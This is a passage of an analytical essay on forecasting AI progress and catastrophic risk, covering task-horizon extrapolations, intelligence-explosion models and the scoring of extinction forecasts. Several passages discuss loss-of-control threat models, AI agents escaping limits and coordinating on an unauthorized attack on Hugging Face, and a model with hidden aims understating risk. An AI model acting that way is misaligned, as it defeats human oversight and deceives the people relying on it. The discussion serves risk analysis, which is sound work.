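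The dates could also move back if AI companies or governments agreed to limit the pace, as thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* points out. The extrapolation from GPT-6 Astra reaches a working year in 20 months, in May 2028. If an agreement halved the pace after six months, the remaining 14 months would become 28 and the date would move to the middle of 2029. Companies could also withhold models without slowing their development. According to Live Science, OpenAI has abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. If other companies did the same, METR's chart would level off because it includes only public models, even as the models inside the companies continued to improve.

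### From an extrapolation to a probability

A forecaster who wants a probability rather than a date has to decide how much to trust each version of the extrapolation. Suppose they assign probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to the first table's doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days. With either of the two shorter doubling times, AI reaches a 50% task horizon of one working year by the end of 2028, so the probability of reaching it by then is 75% if the trend holds. A 20% chance that a shortage or a pause stops the trend first would lower the probability to 60%.

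Requiring 80% success would reduce the probability much further. For Opus 4.6, with the β of 0.6 assumed earlier, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, AI needs another 3.3 doublings, and only the 89-day trend is fast enough to produce them by the end of 2028. The probability is then 25% × 80%, or 20%, and it still covers only well-specified software tasks.

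## From a capability trend to a claim about superintelligence

A forecaster can't treat a 20% chance that AI can do a working year's worth of software tasks by the end of 2028 as a 20% chance of superintelligence without also claiming that the tests reflect real work, that AI can do AI research, that this makes AI improve faster, and that the result surpasses people at everything else too. Measurements support some of these claims, but the others rest only on arguments.

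### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence does not specify how far AI must exceed the best humans, or how many fields it may be bad at. Other definitions have different thresholds.

| Source | What AI has to beat | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematician I. J. Good, 1965, on an "ultraintelligent machine" | The cleverest human, at every intellectual activity | "Far" |
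| Nick Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, in virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | The best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |
| Paul Christiano's one-in-three forecast, 2026 | A government | Enough to overthrow it |

An AI that outperformed every living scientist and programmer but could not negotiate would not meet the first three definitions. It might still satisfy Christiano's, since a cyberattack or a pathogen could bring down a government.

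None of these definitions corresponds to a point on any chart of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's definition comes closest to giving a number, but that number is above the maximum score on ordinary tests. If the median professional scores 60 out of 100 and the best humans score 80, superintelligence starts at 120.

METR's task horizon has a similar limit, because it measures tasks by how long they take humans, which is undefined for tasks no human can do. A rising horizon can show that AI is catching up with skilled humans, but not how far it has surpassed them. The Epoch index has no ceiling, but nobody has established which score, if any, corresponds to beating the best humans in every field.

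"Singularity" can mean something much less demanding than superintelligence. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and reports that leading AI developers think they have reached it. A singularity in that sense could come years before superintelligence, or without it.

### What has happened, what would follow and what someone expects

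The following sentences about AI progress sound alike but need very different support:

- "The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months." This describes past measurements, and is wrong only if they are.
- "If this continues, AI will complete tasks that take a person weeks in 2027." This is arithmetic with a condition attached, and it stays true even if the trend stops tomorrow.
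- "There is a 40% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030." This needs a probability that the trend continues, and another for each step between software tasks and superintelligence.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, mostly keeps to the first two when it discusses task length. It says that if the trend holds, AI could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. The arithmetic is right, since doubling every four months from 12 hours in February 2026 gives 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks, by June 2027. But the essay describes these as tasks that AI can "reliably complete", while a footnote says the figures are for a 50% success rate.

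Other statements are harder to classify. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title gives a date but no probability, and "looks like" could mean 51% or 95%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a more exact forecast by Clark, who gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI that "could autonomously build its own successor". This forecast has an event, a date and a probability, but the event is not superintelligence, because the successor might be only slightly better than the AI that built it.

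### The steps in between

The usual argument from a capability trend to a catastrophe has seven steps.

| Step | Main objection |
|---|---|
| 1. The trend continues | Money, chips or new ideas may run out |
| 2. The tests measure real work | AI does best on tasks with answers that a computer can check |
| 3. At some level on the trend, AI can do AI research | Choosing what to research may be a separate skill |
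| 4. Automated research speeds up AI progress | Research also needs computing power for experiments |
| 5. The speed-up outlasts diminishing returns | Each discovery may make the next one harder to find |
| 6. The resulting AI exceeds humans in every field | It may excel only where success is easy to check |
| 7. Humans lose control of it | People may limit its power, or give it goals they share |

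If each step has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a 48% chance. At 80% per step, the chance is 21%. As with Carlsmith's premises, people may set the probabilities of later steps too low.

The product also covers only one route to losing control. Ordinary progress could lead to superintelligence without the fourth and fifth steps, though probably later, and humans could lose control of AI that falls well short of superintelligence. The probability of losing control by any route is therefore at least as high as the product.

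### From the task horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project deals with the third step by choosing a level. Its AI Futures Model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The next milestone is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed by superintelligence. The original version of the model extended METR's trend until the 80% task horizon reached a chosen length, treated this as the arrival of the Automated Coder, and then simulated how much AI's own research would speed up further progress.

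No measurement shows what that length should be. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, only three months after the model came out. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

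If the task horizon doubles every four months, lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months. Requiring a ten-year task horizon for an Automated Coder, instead of Kokotajlo's one year, would push the date back by 13 months. The shape of the trend matters at least as much. If Opus 4.6 had an 80% task horizon of about 1.2 hours in February 2026, steady doubling every four months would bring it to 2,000 hours in September 2029. Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier, probably in large part because the model allows the doubling time to shrink.

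Later in 2026 the project stopped relying on the task horizon alone, partly because there might be no finite horizon long enough for AI to replace engineers. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The forecasters prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the gain above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

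This method still depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, the wait is 15 months. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the wait is 44 months.

The same revision made the forecasters' dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they had not agreed whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. A pause in 2027 would therefore not prove the dates wrong. Anyone who quotes mid-2028 as their date for superintelligence omits this condition and skips two milestones.

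### How much AI already helps

Anthropic's essay contains the most detailed public evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. In May 2026 Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold.

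Claude improved fastest on tasks where people had already set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Claude's ability to choose a research direction is less certain. Anthropic picked 129 moments because the researcher had gone off course, and asked various Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

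Even if AI does most research tasks very quickly, research as a whole may not go much faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

Naam is more skeptical. The economists he cites believe that spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, AI progress could get faster for years without AI speeding up its own development, and would slow down when the money ran short.

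Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that would speed up even if outside inputs, such as human labor and computing power, did not grow. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

### A model of the feedback

A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 shows what decides the outcome:

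dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable AI with half the computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, L is the amount of research labor, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better.

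Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms increase the amount of research it can do in proportion, so that L grows in step with A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

where k is another constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k·A^(λ−β). Whenever A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

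| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 0 | The same | 5 years | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 10.1 years | No limit |

In the top row, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, so efficiency would become infinite in less than four years. In the bottom row, AI still does all the research and improves a thousandfold, but more and more slowly.

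Nothing real becomes infinitely efficient, so the top row must stop being accurate at some point. By the 25th doubling, developers would have less than a week to find the improvements, build them into a new AI and put it to work on the next ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. The AI Futures Project made a related correction in 2026 by allowing for the time needed to train new models, which made very fast progress less probable.

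Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by any fixed date. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, the second three, the third two and the fourth one and a half, so that the nth takes six months divided by n. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the total time they take still grows without limit.

Researchers use "intelligence explosion" in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper that uses it for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The two groups could expect the same future and still give very different probabilities of an "intelligence explosion".

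### What is known about the real values

Nobody has measured λ and β separately with any confidence, but researchers can estimate their ratio, λ ÷ β, from past growth. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the ratio is above 1, λ − β is positive, and in the simple model fully automated research accelerates.

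Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the boundary. Small changes in the data move it above or below 1. The estimates of algorithmic progress that they list include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort still tripled, these would give ratios of 0.83 and 2.1.

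The September paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), expresses more confidence that feedback would dominate. It points out that AI systems can be copied, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced AI. According to 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, it cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio, from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and such a ratio persisted, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

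The simple model can produce this result, but only with strong feedback or a fast start. If λ − β is 0.2, a tenfold acceleration takes almost seven times as long as the first doubling, so the first doubling would have to take about 11 weeks for the acceleration to happen within 18 months. At today's pace, with algorithms tripling in efficiency every year, a doubling takes seven and a half months. Starting from that pace, λ − β would have to be about 0.55 to reach a tenfold acceleration in 18 months. Suddenly adding millions of AI researchers could provide the fast start, but if λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress only about 32 times as fast.

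Those calculations assume full automation. For the partial automation of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index must increase research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself. From past data, they estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 raises the index by 6.5 points. If the ratio is 1, the threshold is about 15% more research effort per point (1 ÷ 6.5).

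Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, that is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

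That conclusion is sensitive to the ratio. At 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8%, which is below the 9% estimate. But that estimate assumes that productivity has risen fourfold, which is very likely too high. If productivity has only doubled, the gain is 4.4% per point, which is below the threshold for every ratio in their range. The gain may also be higher for the latest models than the average since early 2025.

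Experts and superforecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 doubted that growth in effective computing power, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

### How a shortage of computing power changes the result

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 to train the final versions of its models, and most of the rest for experiments.

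If progress depends equally on research labor and on computing power for experiments, research effort is the square root of labor times the square root of computing power. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, if computing power grows in step with AI labor, λ − β is 0.2 and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If computing power stays fixed and the AI researchers are just as good, only half of λ counts, so the difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

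Computing power would matter even more if researchers could not replace experiments with thought at all. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how far thought can replace experiments have been inconclusive. They add in an appendix that some algorithms bring large gains only when developers train very large models, so automated researchers might invent better algorithms that no one has the computing power to use.

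AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each cost $50 million. If AI makes the second stage nearly free but cannot improve the first, progress would look like an explosion while the total cost fell from $100 million, but the cost would stop falling at about $50 million.

However, computing power will not stay fixed. Companies with better AI can earn more money, buy more chips and use them to produce still better AI. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not, but the acceleration would be slower because companies have to build data centers and power stations first. Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, but they want governments to prepare for one before knowing whether any of these obstacles will prevent it.

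### Better at research or better at everything

AI could become superhuman at AI research and stay mediocre elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback to continue. They think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate on tasks with quick, clear results, such as programming and mathematics, than on all tasks. Such an AI might still discover how to learn from very little data, and then improve rapidly at everything else.

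Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could improve at everything without gaining power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accepts that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But electric generators spread for nearly 40 years before they made much difference to productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error on the road.

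Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because people use tools. They argue that AI should be compared with humans who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those humans. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks and people are already close to that limit.

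*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI system, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies can adopt their own models immediately. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that current AI learns inefficiently. The project also sees no reason why forecasting skill should be limited to the human level, which has risen as researchers identified superforecasters and combined them into teams.

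The project explains superintelligence by comparing intelligence with size. Nobody can say exactly whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. This is a good answer to the charge that the concept of superintelligence is incoherent, although it does not help anyone find the date on which AI becomes superintelligent.

The project has the better argument about AI research. Much of that research takes place on computers inside companies that want to use their newest models, so the slow spread of electricity through factories is a poor guide to how fast it will move. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about what happens outside those companies. Anthropic agrees with them that greater intelligence does not shorten the decades needed to see a drug's long-term effects, or allow an election sooner than a constitution permits.

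Their comparison with AI-assisted humans works only while the human contributes something. They concede that in chess a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. If the same became true of military planning or scientific research, people using AI would do no better than AI alone and would have to decide whether to follow advice they could not check.

Members of both camps have also looked for agreement in a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025). It says that AI will probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but continue to fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. It also says that nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring. Someone can therefore doubt that superintelligence is near and still want to know how much AI research a company has automated.

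### The step without a measurement

AI exceeding humans in every field would not necessarily mean that humans lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access. The AI Futures Project thinks that such measures suit AI of roughly human ability, but that using them against a superintelligence that wanted to defeat them would be like using ordinary computer security against a national intelligence agency.

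No experiment can settle this in advance, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate. Suppose someone counted ten serious incidents of AI escaping its limits, none of which ended in a takeover. Laplace's rule would give an 8% chance that the next one will. But the AI systems in those incidents were probably too weak to take over even if they had tried, so the figure would be almost useless for estimating the risk from stronger ones.

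The incidents are still evidence about parts of the argument. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can work together on something nobody authorized, but not how often more capable agents would do this, or whether they would succeed against people who expected it. Anthropic says that the rare misbehavior of present models could become more frequent as each model builds the next, but also that capable models could solve alignment problems that humans have not.

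Christiano finds the arguments and incidents worrying enough to speak of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His judgement deserves weight because he has studied the question for years.

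## Checking a forecast that may never be scored

Christiano's years of study are a reason to listen to him, but they don't show how accurate his probabilities are. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's accuracy by comparing each day's forecast with whether it rained. A forecast of human extinction has only one result, and nobody would be alive to record it if extinction happened.

### The Brier score

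The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. If someone's credence is q and they report p, their expected score is

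q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Exaggerating or hedging the forecast therefore makes the expected score worse.

| Forecast of a catastrophe within ten years | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After a decade without a catastrophe, the scores for forecasts of 1% and 10% differ by only 0.0099. A weather forecaster's score worsens by more than that if they say 68% instead of 70% on a day when it rains. A decade without a catastrophe is 1.1 times as probable if the correct figure is 1% as it is if the correct figure is 10% (0.99 ÷ 0.90). Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely and updated by Bayes' theorem would need about 31 such decades to become 95% sure of the lower one.

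Even very different forecasts are hard to tell apart by the outcome. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the skeptics gave a 0.12% probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group gave 20%. If no such catastrophe occurs by then, the skeptics will have given that outcome a probability only 1.25 times as high as the worried group did.

If the event is extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the scores in the last column of the table. Any score that can be calculated will be p², which is lowest when p is zero. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore answer 0% whatever they believed, so the rule would no longer be proper. Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, describes Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts as choosing an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. He calls the waiting "not wholly satisfactory"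 when the forecast is the death of all humans.

### The charge that nobody can prove it wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a broader objection that month. She told CNN, in an article carried by Scripps News, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Otherwise, she said, they become like religious arguments.

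Taken strictly, this would rule out every probability except 0% and 100%, because a dry day doesn't disprove a 70% chance of rain. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether such figures are reliable, and nobody can collect one for extinction. Khlaaf's objection therefore does apply to Hubinger's forecast. If humanity is alive and well in September 2036, he can say he claimed only that the risk was above 10%.

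Her objection applies less to bolder forecasts with closer dates. If Marcus Williams is right about a 70% chance within three years, three years without regulation or a slowdown would have only a 30% chance of passing safely, so a safe outcome would count heavily against him. When CNN asked Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project whether he doubted that the current path leads to superintelligence, he said it was "going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". He sounds far more confident than Hubinger, but his claim has no date, so no year without superintelligence could contradict it.

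The argument about how AI would kill everyone is the hardest to test. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, pointed out that building a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are public, yet the weapons are rare because governments control the supplies. Nate Soares thinks such details are irrelevant, since an AI that could improve itself would find methods beyond human imagination. A chess novice can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without predicting the moves. But that prediction is based on a long record of grandmasters beating novices, and no such record exists for superintelligence. If forecasters can answer every practical objection by appealing to an unimaginable method, no practical objection can count against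 the forecast, which is Khlaaf's complaint.

Xing accepts such reasoning in casual conversation but wants laws to rest on physical evidence and measurable consequences. Many of the intermediate claims can meet that standard. Researchers can test whether AI agents break rules to reach a goal, or whether a model helps untrained people make a virus, even though they can't test the conclusion.

### Jurkovic's letter

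Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, has made a forecast that people can partly check quite soon. On 26 November 2026 he published an open letter on X, "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". According to Webdunia's *2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI* (2026), he put the chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 at roughly 5–20%. The cause could be an AI that has escaped control and taken over the world, or severe disruption to people's way of life from AI. He also gave about even odds that humanity will be destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 unless people deliberately slow development of the most advanced AI. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) left out that condition.

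Jurkovic also advised families to store two weeks' food and water and keep cash in case online banking fails. He was plainly thinking of disasters that most people would survive, so someone could record that his 2027 forecast had come true. The criterion for scoring it is less clear. In December 2020, for example, COVID-19 restrictions kept many families apart, but others celebrated normally. A usable rule might require that, on 25 December 2027, a disruption caused by AI leaves at least 100 million people without electricity, working payments or permission to travel.

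Suppose a reader is torn evenly between the top of Jurkovic's range, 20%, and a skeptic's 1%. A safe 2027 has an 80% chance on the first view and a 99% chance on the second. If the year is safe, the reader's credence in the 20% view should become

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 44.7%

If a reader starts with equal credence in the 20% view and the skeptic's 1%, a safe year lowers the credence in the 20% view only to about 45%. If each view implies the same risk for the following year, the reader's overall probability falls only from 10.5% to 9.5%. A disaster would be much more informative, raising the credence in the 20% view to 95%. If the higher view is instead 5%, the bottom of Jurkovic's range, a safe year lowers the credence in it only from 50% to 49%.

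Survival can be evidence that the risk of catastrophe is lower than feared, even if nobody would have been around to observe a catastrophe. Someone who jumps with a parachute of doubtful quality and lands safely has good reason to think better of the parachute, though they could never have reported its failure.

Repeated safe years can add up to strong evidence if the danger is the same each year. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* illustrates this with two coins, one two-headed and one fair, where tails means catastrophe. Someone flips one of the coins repeatedly without knowing which it is, and each head makes them more confident that it is the two-headed one. If they start from even odds, five heads in a row reduce the probability that the coin is fair to 3%.

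Jurkovic expects the danger to grow. If we take 10% for 2027 and treat his two events as one, reaching 50% by the end of 2030 requires a yearly risk of about 18% from 2028 onwards. After a safe 2027, his figures would still imply a 44% chance of disaster by the end of 2030, so it would be wrong to call the letter refuted on 1 January 2028. Four safe years would be stronger evidence against it. If nobody slows AI down and humans are still in charge at the end of 2030, a reader who began by thinking his 50% and a skeptic's 1% equally likely to be right should then give his figure a 34% chance of being right. If there is a slowdown, the forecast no longer applies, so it would help if Jurkovic said now what would count as one.

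### Questions that resolve sooner

Because an extinction forecast can't be scored, researchers have looked for earlier events that should change people's minds about it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change that probability. Sometimes they did this assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

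The researchers ranked the questions by their value of information, which depends on how much forecasters expect the answer to change their forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1% and says a certain disaster would raise it to 50%, but gives the disaster a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Learning whether the disaster happens would change the forecaster's probability of extinction by an average of 0.01 percentage points. Now suppose a second event has an even chance of happening, and would move the forecaster to 1.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens would change the probability by 0.5 points, about 50 times as much.

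Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems in any country would do something like keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election or freeze the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. Another was whether, by 2050, developers would have to disable an AI worth more than $5 million after it sought power, for example by hacking. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to this, though judges could disagree on whether OpenAI disabled an AI or only stopped a faulty evaluation.

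The highest-ranked question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths that people failed to respond to effectively, scored only 6.3% of the maximum. The popular question of when machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. These ratings come from eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking them as the questions start to resolve in 2030. The ratings also measure only how closely the forecasters believe an indicator is connected to extinction, so they can't show that the connection is real. And writing the questions took more than 20 interviews, which is too much work for most topics.

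### Harms small enough to observe

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score because such disasters happen more often and leave survivors to record them. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey included a question about the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

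If the yearly risk is constant, the superforecasters' figure gives a 39% chance of such an event within ten years, and the public's gives 16%. Someone who initially gives the two figures equal credence should raise their credence in the superforecasters' figure to 71% if an event happens within ten years, and lower it to 42% if none does. Ten years of observation would therefore be better evidence about the risk of harm on this scale than a quiet decade is about the risk of extinction.

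The forecasts in the larger study of 272 experts could also be checked by counting catastrophes. If 18 risks each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, we should expect more than 1.8 catastrophes on average, counting a disaster once for every category it fits. This holds even if the risks are connected, although then none or many might well happen at once. But some catastrophes would be hard to count, because the study's definition included civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as well as mass deaths and financial losses, according to IDM. Accountants could agree on whether losses had passed $100 billion, but people may never agree on whether damage to democracy was civilization-scale.

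Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from smaller losses. Small asteroid impacts are evidence about large ones because both follow the same physics. For AI, the forecasters in the ninth survey most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A software error that cuts power to a hospital is very weak evidence about whether AI systems would try to take over. A small disaster might even make a large one less likely by frightening governments into action. If so, a higher count of small disasters would partly be a sign that a large one is less likely.

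### Rewards for predicting other people

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. This method gives a result in weeks instead of decades. It works best when the forecasters are well informed and answer independently.

Scoring forecasts by their distance from the group's median rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think the risk is 10% but expects the median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the median, they expect a penalty of 0.0081 for reporting 10% and none for reporting 1%. They do best by hiding what they know, unless they can persuade the group first. If the group has overlooked something, the forecasters who also overlook it get the best scores.

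### AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard started in September with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and shows the median of their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with those of its human experts, for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity:

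| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts | Not given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, Harford quoted less than 5% for that year, perhaps from a later run. The models also forecast smaller harms at several levels, such as 100,000 deaths or an equivalent $220 billion in damage, and people will be able to score some of those forecasts.

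The case for trusting such forecasts is that AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July the institute found that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition that summer, but compares such results to exhibition matches. Agents can do a week's research in half an hour, but they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident.

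All this evidence comes from questions that resolved soon, so AI forecasters face the same doubt as human superforecasters. They may also do worse on conditional questions, such as how the risk changes if AI improves faster than expected. The dashboard's models estimated that a catastrophe by 2030 would then be 1.42 times as likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year earlier, and that experts still think AI is worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions.

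The four models' estimates also aren't independent. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they were probably trained on much of the same writing about p(doom), as Kauk suspected of the models in his survey. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to give a low figure.

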